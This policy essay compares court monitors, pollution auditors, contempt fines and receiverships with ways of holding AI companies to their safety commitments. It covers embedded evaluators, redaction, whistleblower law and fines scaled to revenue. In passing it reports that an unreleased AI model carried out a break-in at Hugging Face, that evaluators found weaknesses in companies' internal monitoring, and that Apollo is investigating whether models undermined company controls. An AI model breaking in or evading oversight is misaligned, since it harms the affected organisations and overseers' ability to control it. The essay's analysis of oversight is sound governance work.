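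Anthropic retreated from its central promise with unusual openness, but that doesn't settle whether the change was wrong. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, concludes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't fulfil. An abandoned promise that stays on paper misleads everyone who relies on it. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

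Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments without clear justification, and that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening. But a log helps outsiders judge a change only after the company has decided on it. A stronger rule would let a company tighten its framework at once, as OpenAI needed to do after the Hugging Face breach, but require it to announce any loosening at least 30 days ahead and get approval from someone outside its management. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks AI models can complete grows by about a fifth in 30 days, so the delay would rarely make a framework badly out of date.

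Anthropic's existing Long-Term Benefit Trust could fill that role. It can approve or reject the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports, but the board only has to consult it, not get its approval, when changing the policy itself.

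## What kind of monitoring detects a failure to comply?

Even when a promise is precise, somebody has to check whether the organisation keeps it. In police cases the monitor does this, and AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators do something similar. How much monitors and evaluators can detect depends on what they can see, who chooses and pays them, what they may publish, and whether they measure results as well as paperwork.

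### How a court monitor works

In 2018 NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, described the usual arrangement for monitoring companies, which resembles the one for monitoring police. A court order or settlement gives the monitor access to the records and staff it needs. The company pays the monitor, but the monitor owes it no duties and should not work for it for at least a year after the monitoring ends. The monitor normally starts by writing a work plan in consultation with both sides, and the plan can settle details that the order or settlement left open.

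Suppose a decree requires sergeants to review every use-of-force report within a week. The monitor draws 100 reports at random from a list of all those filed in the past six months, and reviewers check each file using a checklist. If sergeants handled 93 properly, the police department scores 93% and fails a 95% standard. The monitor also interviews staff and watches training, then typically shows both sides a draft before filing a public report with the judge.

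Files contain only what staff wrote down. Officials negotiating work plans for company settlements have therefore considered mystery shoppers, who pose as customers to see what employees do when they don't know they're being checked.

### What a 95% standard can miss

A random sample can be lucky or unlucky. If a police department follows a rule 90% of the time, it will pass a 95% test on 100 files only if the sample contains five failures or fewer. The probability of that is

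P(X ≤ 5) = Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(100−*k*), summed from *k* = 0 to 5,

which comes to about 6%. The table gives the chance of passing for other samples and other rates of compliance.

| True rate of compliance | 20 files | 100 files | 400 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39% | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| 95% | 74% | 62% | 56% |
| 97% | 88% | 92% | 99% |

With only 20 files, a department that complies 90% of the time still passes about two times in five. If the monitor samples 100 files every quarter for two years, that department has a 38% chance of passing at least once but almost no chance of passing all eight times, which is a good statistical reason to require sustained compliance. But a department that complies 97% of the time would pass all eight tests only about half the time. Pooling the samples into one of 800 files would be fairer, because the 97% department would nearly always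 pass and the 90% department would nearly always fail.

A percentage also counts every failure equally. A department with 1,000 force reports a year could mishandle 50 and pass, even if those 50 included its worst cases. If one file in 100 conceals a serious abuse, a random sample of 100 files will include none of them about 37% of the time. A monitor should therefore read the file on every shooting and sample only minor incidents.

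Sampling also can't reveal an incident that nobody recorded. Officers in Washington long failed to file most of the required force reports, so a sample of the filed reports could have made their conduct look much better than it was. To find unreported incidents, a monitor has to start from another list, such as arrests or hospital visits.

AI developers make so few major releases that a percentage standard hardly works. One failure in five releases means a score of 80%, so a 95% standard would require a perfect record. A perfect record is also weak evidence that a company is reliable. A company with an 80% chance of keeping its testing promise at each release, independently of the others, has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of keeping it five times in a row. That chance would fall below 5% only after 14 releases, and by then the early models would be long out of date.

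Inspectors therefore have to check every release thoroughly. If they notice only half of the failures, the same company has a 59% chance of appearing to have a clean record. Real failures are probably not independent, because they are likely to cluster when a competitor is about to release something better.

### Who pays and chooses the monitor?

The Peace Officers Research Association of California, a police federation, argues that monitors have a financial reason to find fault because their pay, which it puts at up to $2 million a year, ends when the decree does. It also says that the requirements keep changing and that police departments can't challenge a monitor's findings. It reports that Cleveland's monitor resigned after several scandals and billing irregularities.

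The incentive is real, but judges decide when a decree ends, and the federation exaggerates when it writes that monitors do. In its own account of Cleveland, the city and the Justice Department asked to end the decree in February 2026, and the judge was holding it up.

Monitors can also have reasons to be lenient, such as the approaching final deadline in Prince George's County. The two sides often have a say in who becomes the monitor, so a monitor who hopes for work in another city has a reason not to seem too harsh. According to NAAG, Justice Department guidance for corporate criminal cases has the company propose at least three candidates, and the department picks one of them.

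The Justice Department accepted some of the criticism. In 2021 it held 50 listening sessions with monitors, police chiefs, city officials, civil rights advocates and others. That September, Attorney General Merrick Garland announced changes for police decrees, including a cap on monitors' fees and a rule against leading two monitoring teams at once. Judges would review a monitor's work before renewing the appointment, and after five years a city would get a hearing to show its progress and try to end the case.

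The 2021 changes applied mainly to new decrees, and few followed. Springfield, Massachusetts, agreed to one in 2022. The Justice Department also negotiated decrees with Louisville and Minneapolis, but no judge had approved either when the new administration moved to drop both in May 2025. There has therefore been little chance to see whether the changes work.

They also targeted cost and delay more than the other main complaint, which was that monitors measure process rather than results. Nearly everyone Chanin interviewed about whether reforms last said that trends in outcomes were the most useful measure. But the figures were often missing. Cincinnati's complaint authority, for example, began collecting data in 2005, about three years after the reform started. A monitor can't reconstruct a baseline later, so data collection should start before any of the reforms.

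### An experiment with pollution auditors

Economists have tested what happens when inspectors no longer depend on the people they inspect. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Among other safeguards, an audit firm could inspect the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

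*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which the researchers worked with the state regulator to change this system for a random half of 473 plants. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then did "back-checks", unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

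Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often placing them just below it. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were more honest under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Honest reports gave those plants a reason to clean up, which they might not have had if the regulator never punished anyone.

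The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The results also come from one industry-heavy state over two years. But they are much stronger evidence than anything available on police monitors, because the researchers randomly assigned plants to the two systems and measured the pollution themselves.

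Back-checks work well when there are many readings to sample. If each reading has an independent 20% chance of a second visit, an auditor who fakes five readings has a 33% chance of escaping every check, and one who fakes 20 has about a 1% chance. A judge could use the same method on a police monitor by hiring a second team to regrade a fifth of the files, which would give the city a way to challenge the grades. Paying the monitor a fixed fee for each assessment would also weaken the incentive to prolong a case. The 2021 fee cap would have limited how much a monitor could gain from delay, but it would not have tested whether the grades were right.

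### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outsiders usually tested an AI model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every model its staff use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had a stake in arguing for embedded evaluators because it was preparing to place its own inside companies, but the Hugging Face example supports its argument.

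In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. Nolan (2026) described the access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

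Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's standards for evaluators include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture looks less independent than METR because it announced a business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

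METR had already examined parts of Anthropic's safety work. In March it reviewed the unredacted version of the company's report on whether one of its models might commit sabotage (METR, 2026). That month it also reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. In October, after a similar exercise at OpenAI, METR reported new weaknesses there too. These attacks resemble Gujarat's back-checks because the evaluator tests the safeguard instead of reading the company's description of it.

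METR soon used the new access to write *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. That speedup bears directly on whether Anthropic has reached the automated-research threshold in its safety policy. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

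METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they still have to rely on METR's judgement. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions from it.

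Secrecy can be legitimate, and court monitors deal with it too. A 2012 settlement with five large US banks let them mark material as confidential. If the government thought the law required it to release that material, the banks had ten days to seek a court order blocking the release (NAAG). Anthropic doesn't have to convince a court before it redacts something from METR's report.

After Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

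Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states the pilot's terms unusually clearly. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can study a handful of models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), and review selected tests of deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

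OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because an unreleased model carried out the Hugging Face break-in. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, so somebody with power over the company will see the findings withheld from the public.

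Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate, among other things, whether models have tried to undermine the company's controls during internal use (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research, 2026). OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But according to the blogger Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. A police monitor has more freedom to publish what staff say. For example, the monitor in Chicago published what supervisors had said about staff shortages.

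Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. He thinks OpenAI may have satisfied a weaker pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

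| | Access | Independence | Publication | Measurement of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Police monitor** | Files and staff, under a court order | A judge appoints the monitor; the city pays while the case lasts | Regular public reports | Limited |
| **Gujarat auditor, new system** | Three visits a year | Random assignment, central pay, back-checks | Reports go to the plant and the regulator | Direct measurement of pollution |
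| **METR at Anthropic** | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic chose METR and grants the access | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact | Partial: the effect of AI on research speed |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Selected models and tests for six weeks | Unpaid, but OpenAI approves the staff | Nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions | Partial: how well tests catch bad behaviour |
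| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Selected models, records and staff for four months | OpenAI sets the limits of access | Two reports; limits on using what employees say | Partial: whether models subverted controls |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic offers the best access of the three AI arrangements, but the company being inspected still controls it. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

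METR has found and published weaknesses that neither company had reported, so "no" is too strong. But the objection that companies can revoke its access is sound. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it probably depends on any one company less for money than for access. An evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report has the same reason to be lenient as the old Gujarat auditors, even if it takes no fee.

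### What insiders can report

Employees may know about a broken promise that no outside evaluator would think to look for. Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's failure to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised came from anonymous insiders. But employees notice problems haphazardly, and they risk their jobs by reporting them.

SB 53 forbids AI developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It protects only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. A product engineer who learns that the company skipped a promised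 test might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would protect more people, including former employees and independent contractors. Whistleblowers would need only a reasonable belief that something was wrong, and could report it inside the company or to the authorities. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) judge in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill already meets most of the standards for a strong law, but they warn that it might not cover evaluators hired to test frontier models or employees who report breaches of state AI laws.

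These two gaps matter because the METR and Apollo teams are among the outsiders most likely to discover a broken pledge, and the duty to follow a safety framework comes from state law. AIWI (2026), a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says that wording about an "appropriate response" also limits the bill's protection for reports of public danger. An employee who raised the alarm before the company had responded might be unsure whether the bill applied.

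### Requiring evaluators by law

In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed federal legislation covering embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the pace of development. According to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants states to be able to set stricter rules in most areas, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from liability for harm.

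A law could stop a company from ending an evaluator's access after a bad report, which would answer SE Gyges's best objection. But Gujarat's audits failed even though they were compulsory, because the plants chose and paid the auditors. In his September essay, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors work for the government, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI picked their own evaluators.

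Under a scheme modelled on Gujarat's, a public body would assign evaluators to companies, pay them a fixed rate from an industry levy, and have a second team repeat some of their tests. It would also decide disputes about redactions. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same chimney, because two honest teams may disagree about what a model's behaviour means.

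There may also be too few evaluators to assign. Gujarat's experiment began with 42 audit firms, while Anthropic and OpenAI are both relying on METR. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI, which suggests how closely connected the field is. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and ensure they have enough money and access.

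## Which sanctions make an unwilling organisation comply?

Detecting a breach is only half of enforcement. An organisation that is able to keep a promise, and that weighs only costs and benefits, will keep it if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that someone detects the breach and penalises it, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *G* is what the organisation gains from the breach. If skipping a safety test is worth $10 million and the chance of a penalty is one in four, the penalty has to be more than $40 million. For public officials, *F* can include embarrassment and *G* can include votes.

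Monitors raise *p*, while courts and regulators can raise *F*. Sanctions tend to start with something mild, such as a critical report, and escalate through contempt findings and fines to the loss of funding or control.

### Adverse reports

A court-appointed monitor has overseen New York City's jails on Rikers Island for more than ten years, under a consent decree that followed a class action over detainees' civil rights. In November 2026 the monitor, Steve Martin, reported that officers in one restrictive unit were strip-searching detainees whenever they moved between their cells and the dayroom. The jails' policy called for a search only when someone entered or left the unit (Kost, 2026, *Rikers detainees were routinely strip-searched in violation of policy, monitor finds*). A security memo from July 2023 had told officers to go beyond this policy. The city's correction department should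 have consulted Martin before issuing the memo, but his team learned of it only in October 2026. The department then agreed to withdraw it.

Withdrawing a memo takes almost no effort, and the department said that various leaders had not known about this one. Martin's reports have done much less to reduce violence in the jails, which depends on staffing and supervision. The Nunez Independent Monitor's *Status Report* (2026), which his team filed in September, describes officers abandoning their posts, unsecured cell doors, and drugs and weapons throughout the jails.

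Police departments have also disregarded bad reports. Walker describes the first report by Washington's police monitor in 2002 as a "blistering criticism" of the lack of progress, yet the department was not released from oversight until 2008.

A report has more effect when its reader has power over the organisation. On 1 September 2026, the chief of staff to New York's correction commissioner, Stanley Richards, told managers to share no "idea, strategy, or work" with the monitor, Martin, before briefing Richards. Martin learned of this through an anonymous tip and sent a letter to the judge, Laura Taylor Swain. Richards quickly promised to address Martin's concerns, and a week after receiving the letter Swain warned the department that the monitor's direct access to staff was "indispensable" (Kost (2026), in *NYC jail reform seemed on track*).

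### Contempt findings

When a judge holds a federal agency in contempt, the public finding is usually the whole punishment.

*The Endgame of Administrative Law* (Parrillo, 2018) examined thousands of court opinions to see what judges do when the federal government disobeys them. It found more than 80 opinions with a contempt finding against an agency or its officials, but judges tried to fine an agency in only 12 cases, according to The Regulatory Review's *Achieving Agency Compliance* (2017). Appeals courts consistently blocked those fines. One reason is sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the government without its consent. Congress has consented to suits that ask for an order, but not to suits for money damages, and lawyers disagree about whether that consent covers contempt fines.

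Higher courts have also avoided ruling that such penalties are impossible. An agency's lawyers therefore can't promise its head that nothing will happen.

Judges also have a practical reason to hold back. An agency that misses a deadline will usually blame a shortage of staff, money or information, and a judge can't easily tell whether that is true. Forcing the agency to hurry may lead it to neglect other legal duties or make a bad rule. In one case that Parrillo cites, Judge Weinstein spent six years modifying and clarifying his orders before the federal health department gave Medicare recipients clearer notices of benefit denials.

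Even so, Parrillo concludes that contempt findings substantially deter officials, because officials find them shameful. He quotes a 1985 report that top managers at the Environmental Protection Agency took the possibility of a contempt finding "quite seriously and personally", although, according to the report, it posed no real danger to them.

Shame works only on people who respect the court. The New Republic's *Judges Have One Defense Against Trump They (Mostly) Haven’t Used Yet* describes a civil contempt fine that a federal judge in Minnesota imposed in a case involving the Trump administration. The state's US attorney called the fine "a lawless abuse of judicial power". An official who says that in public, and whose superiors agree, probably loses little by being held in contempt. Judge Swain has held New York City in contempt over Rikers twice in recent years, and the jails are still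 dangerous.

Sovereign immunity makes it harder for judges to punish federal agencies. It doesn't protect private companies, and judges have long fined cities and states.

### Fines

In 1985 a federal judge, Leonard Sand, found that the city of Yonkers, New York, had deliberately kept its housing segregated. In January 1988 the city agreed to pass an ordinance within 90 days that would encourage developers to build subsidised homes in its white neighbourhoods. It then stalled. On 26 July Sand ordered the council to pass the ordinance by 1 August or face fines of $100 on the first day, doubling each day after. Councillors who voted no would each owe $500 a day and could go to jail from 10 August (*Spallone v. United States*, 1990).

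The council voted four to three to defy the order, and the next day Sand held the city and the four councillors in contempt. The fine started at $100 and doubled every day, so it was $6,400 on day 7 and would be $819,200 on day 14. By day 22 the total would be about $419 million, more than the city's operating budget of $337 million, as the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals Court Delays Fines, Jail Terms in Bitter Yonkers Housing Bias Conflict* pointed out at the time.

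An appeals court suspended the penalties on 9 August, then upheld them but capped the city's fine at $1 million a day. The Supreme Court refused to suspend the city's fine any longer. On 9 September, with the fine approaching the cap, the council passed the ordinance by five votes to two.

The Supreme Court had put the penalties against the individual councillors on hold, so only the city's fine was still growing when the council gave way. In 1990 the Court ruled five to four that Sand should have tried fining the city alone before threatening the councillors. It reasoned that fines on individual legislators make them vote to protect their own money instead of considering their constituents or the city's finances. The councillors couldn't be sure in 1988 that their own fines would not come back, so the city's fine may not have been the only reason they gave way. But it was clearly large enough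 to matter. Yonkers had an annual budget of $337 million, or about $920,000 a day, and the council gave way when the daily fine was about to reach that amount.

The same method has worked much less well on prison health care in California. Prisoners sued over poor mental health treatment in 1990, and since 2002 a court order has limited vacancies in mental health jobs to 10%. In 2017 Judge Kimberly Mueller began fining the state $1,000 a day for delays in sending prisoners to mental hospitals. Those fines passed $4.2 million, but nobody had collected them by mid-2024, according to a news report that ArcaMax republished. Mueller had postponed the hearing on them after the prisoners' lawyers said the state was improving.

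In April 2023 the judge began counting much larger fines for understaffing, based on the maximum salary of each job California should have filled. By June 2024 they came to $112 million, and she found top prison officials in contempt (KFF Health News' *US Judge Finds California in Contempt Over Prison Mental Health Staffing*). The fines were less than 0.1% of the state's total budget of roughly $300 billion, though it had a deficit of billions of dollars at the time.

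*Ninth Circuit Upholds Contempt Finding Against State*, by RBGG, a law firm that represents the prisoners, reports that in March 2025 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but struck down the fines wherever they exceeded what the state saved each month by leaving the jobs empty. A fine with that limit can at most remove the gain from a breach. In the deterrence condition, *F* can't exceed *G*, so *p* × *F* can't either, however good the monitoring is.

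The two sides also agreed to spend the fines on bonuses for mental health staff and on supplies, according to the Prison Law Office's *Coleman v. Newsom*, so the state didn't entirely lose the money. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Coleman Fines Expenditure Tracking* (2026) shows that the state had paid $155.2 million into a special fund by late 2024. By June 2026 it had spent $62.5 million of this, including $49.4 million on bonuses for staff who stayed, and $92.6 million was left. This is a sensible use of a fine if the state was short of clinicians because it couldn't attract them, but it funds the reform rather than punishing the delay.

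The judge put the whole prison mental health system into receivership in August 2025. *Ousted BOP Director Appointed Receiver for CDCR Mental Health Care* (Sharman, 2025) described this as "making good on a 30-year-old threat". The receiver, Colette Peters, used to run the federal prison system. The *Receiver’s First Quarterly Report* (Office of the Receiver, 2026) mostly describes hiring, meetings and plans, as expected after a few months, but it also records that the number of prisons rationing mental health care under "triage plans" had fallen from seven to three.

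Arizona's fines were far smaller. The state paid $2.5 million for contempt in a case about health care for 25,000 prisoners (Ground News, *Judge orders takeover of health care operations in Arizona prisons*), or about $100 a prisoner over nearly 14 years of litigation. Judge Roslyn Silver ruled in 2022 that poor care was causing suffering and preventable deaths (Associated Press, *Judge orders takeover of Arizona prison health care operations*, 2026), and in February 2026 she ordered a takeover of the prisons' health care.

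In July, the *Order Appointing Chambers Smith as Receiver* (2026) named Annette Chambers-Smith, a former head of Ohio's prisons, as receiver. News From The States reported that Silver delayed the start by seven days so the state could appeal, which it did within hours. The ACLU's *Jensen v. Thornell* lists an announcement that the Supreme Court had rejected Arizona's attempt to halt the oversight.

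| | Yonkers | California prisons | Arizona prisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the order required** | Pass one ordinance | Fill at least 90% of mental health jobs | Provide adequate health care |
| **Fines** | $100, doubling daily, later capped at $1 million a day | $155.2 million by late 2024 | $2.5 million |
| **How the fines grew** | Exponentially | With the number of empty jobs | Slowly |
| **What happened next** | The council complied 38 days after the contempt finding | A receiver took over in September 2025 | The judge named a receiver in July 2026, and the state appealed |

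The size of the fines explains some of the difference, and so does the nature of the task. A council can pass an ordinance in one evening if enough members change their votes, whereas staffing prisons requires finding several hundred psychiatrists and psychologists willing to work there. Even when a fine secures compliance, it may achieve little. In Yonkers, the council passed the ordinance Sand had ordered, but the Supreme Court noted that private developers would still have to put up money before anyone could live in the new homes.

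### Loss of funds

Ten years after *Brown*, almost no Black children in the South attended school with white children. Congress then passed two laws that together made segregation cost school districts money. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred federal funding for segregated schools, and a 1965 education act created large grants, known as Title I, for districts with many poor children.

Over the next two years, more districts desegregated without a court order. The money may have caused this, but so may the Voting Rights Act of 1965 or the Civil Rights Act, which made lawsuits against school boards more likely. In *Paying for Progress* (2009), the economists Cascio, Gordon and colleagues used the grant formula to separate these causes. A district's grant was its number of poor children multiplied by half its state's average spending per pupil, so two equally poor districts in different states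 stood to lose different amounts.

Suppose two districts in different states each had 40% poor children, and one state spent $300 per pupil and the other $500. The first district would lose $60 per pupil by staying segregated, and the second $100. A rich district with few poor children would lose little in either state. If the money influenced districts' decisions, the difference in desegregation between poor and rich districts should have been larger in the states that spent more. There was no obvious reason for the other new laws to produce that pattern.

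In 1966, each additional $100 of funding at risk per pupil (in 2007 dollars) made a district over eight percentage points less likely to stick with token desegregation, which the study defined as having fewer than 2% of its Black pupils in mixed schools. The average district would have needed about $1,200 per pupil to move beyond token desegregation. This was 72% of what Southern districts typically spent per pupil in the early 1960s, which shows how much money white school boards were willing to give up to keep schools segregated.

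The boards that did desegregate put between 2% and 6% of Black pupils in mixed schools, about what the government required that year. Cascio and colleagues write that districts desegregated "just enough" to get their money. Much greater integration came after 1968, when courts demanded it, and about half of Southern districts eventually came under a court order.

The grants still helped the courts by leaving judges with fewer districts to supervise. Districts with more money at risk were less likely to be under a court order at any point through 1970. Withholding money is also easier than collecting it, as California's uncollected fines show.

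A third party can weaken a threat to withhold funds by replacing the money, and one with enough money could cancel the penalty altogether. Alabama's governor, George Wallace, pressed school districts to defy the Civil Rights Act and offered state money to those that lost their grants. Cascio and colleagues got very similar results when they excluded Alabama, so Wallace's offer doesn't seem to have distorted their findings.

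### Loss of control

The most drastic sanction replaces the people who won't comply, or at least takes the decision away from them. In February 2006, in a separate case from the one about mental health, a federal judge put medical care in California's prisons under a receiver. The receiver could do things that prison officials had no power to do. That October the judge waived state law so that the receiver could raise salaries, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Plata v. Newsom*. Receivership can therefore help an institution that is unable to comply as well as one that is unwilling, whereas a fine helps only if someone spends it on the reform.

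The receivership was still unfinished after twenty years. Kelso (2026) states in *Receiver's Sixty-Second Tri-Annual Report* that by June 2026 the receiver had returned medical care at 31 institutions to the state. Three of those have since closed, and three others were still under the receiver. Kelso, who is the receiver, also reports that drug treatment has expanded and that overdose deaths fell from 2023 to 2024.

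Returning prisons to state control one at a time lets the receiver see how some of them manage before he returns the rest. Police departments usually leave oversight all at once. But the receiver can also return a prison that still has problems. He returned the California Health Care Facility in March 2026, and in the same four-month reporting period the state's inspector general rated its medical care inadequate, both on compliance and on a review of individual cases.

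**Rikers Island.** In January 2026 Judge Swain appointed Nicholas Deml, a former CIA officer who had run Vermont's prisons, as "remediation manager" of New York's jails. She gave him broad powers to carry out the reforms and kept Martin as monitor. Experts told Kost that having a manager and a monitor at the same time is nearly unprecedented. The city also had a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and a new correction commissioner, Richards, who had a reputation as a reformer, so unwillingness at the top seemed less of a problem than before.

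Eight months later, the Nunez Independent Monitor reported that the constitutional violations persisted and that some might have got worse. Officers had left their posts or failed to check on detainees before each of the three most recent deaths in custody. The monitor blamed much of this on inability. Few of the department's leaders had experience running jails day to day, and nobody knew exactly where all the officers were assigned, though Deml's team and a consultant had nearly finished working this out. In November, Martin called the pace of reform "glacial".

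Eight months is too short to judge Deml, since a manager who doesn't know where the staff are has to start by counting them. But a judge who takes control of an institution inherits its disorganisation, which putting a new person in charge doesn't remove.

### When the enforcer withdraws

All these sanctions require someone who wants to use them. For police departments that person is usually the US Attorney General, who answers to the president. George W. Bush's administration brought no new police consent decrees and relied on non-binding letters. Donald Trump's first administration suspended the programme in 2017 and in 2018 limited federal prosecutors' authority in existing cases (Walker).

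The second Trump administration went further in May 2025, when it moved to drop the unapproved decrees with Louisville and Minneapolis. The Justice Department had found patterns of unconstitutional policing in both cities after officers killed Breonna Taylor and George Floyd in 2020, and had filed the decrees in the last weeks of Joe Biden's presidency. By May a new administration controlled enforcement, but the police had not reformed and the investigators' evidence was the same.

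Minneapolis remained under some oversight because it had made a separate settlement with Minnesota's human rights department in 2023, whereas Louisville had no equivalent agreement. A state court enforces the Minneapolis settlement, and an independent evaluator monitors it.

An organisation can take into account the chance that the next administration will not pursue a breach. Suppose the chance of detecting a breach is 60%, but the next administration has only an even chance of pursuing it. The overall chance of a penalty is then 30%, so the penalty has to be twice as large as it would if pursuit were certain, and no penalty is large enough if nobody will pursue the breach. Police decrees nominally last five years and often run much longer, so nearly every department under one will see at least one presidential election before it ends.

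The prison and jail cases have lasted much better. Prisoners brought the two California cases, the Arizona case and the Rikers case as class actions, and their lawyers have kept them going regardless of who was president, the oldest since 1990. In Yonkers, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) joined the Justice Department in asking for sanctions and could have continued alone. Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, so nobody else could continue a case that the attorney general dropped.

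### What would deter an AI company?

So far, most AI companies that broke a safety pledge have faced only bad publicity. That has not made Mistral or Z.ai publish the safety frameworks they promised at the Seoul summit, even though publishing a document takes about as little effort as withdrawing a memo.

Fines have to be very large to matter to the leading developers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported. The most California can seek for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which equals about eight minutes of that revenue.

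Suppose skipping a test let Anthropic release a model a week early, and this raised its revenue for the week by 1%, or about $13 million. A $1 million penalty would not outweigh that gain even if detection were certain. If the chance of a penalty were one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $130 million. The extra profit would be smaller than the extra revenue, but releasing before a competitor might be worth much more than the extra revenue from one week.

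Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer of general-purpose models can owe a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Tying fines to turnover solves part of the problem, but the law uses the previous financial year's figure, and the leading AI companies are growing so fast that this can be a small fraction of the current year's turnover. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion.

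| Possible loss | Amount | Time Anthropic needed to earn it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one violation of SB 53 | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| EU maximum, if every quarter of 2025 had matched the third | $168 million | 22 hours |
| A Pentagon contract worth $200 million | $200 million | 26 hours |
| EU maximum, if every quarter of 2026 matched the third | $2 billion | 11 days |

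A fine imposed in 2026 would therefore cost Anthropic less than a day's revenue, while the same percentage of its 2026 turnover would be about 11 days' revenue. The law could close this gap by basing fines on turnover from the most recent four quarters.

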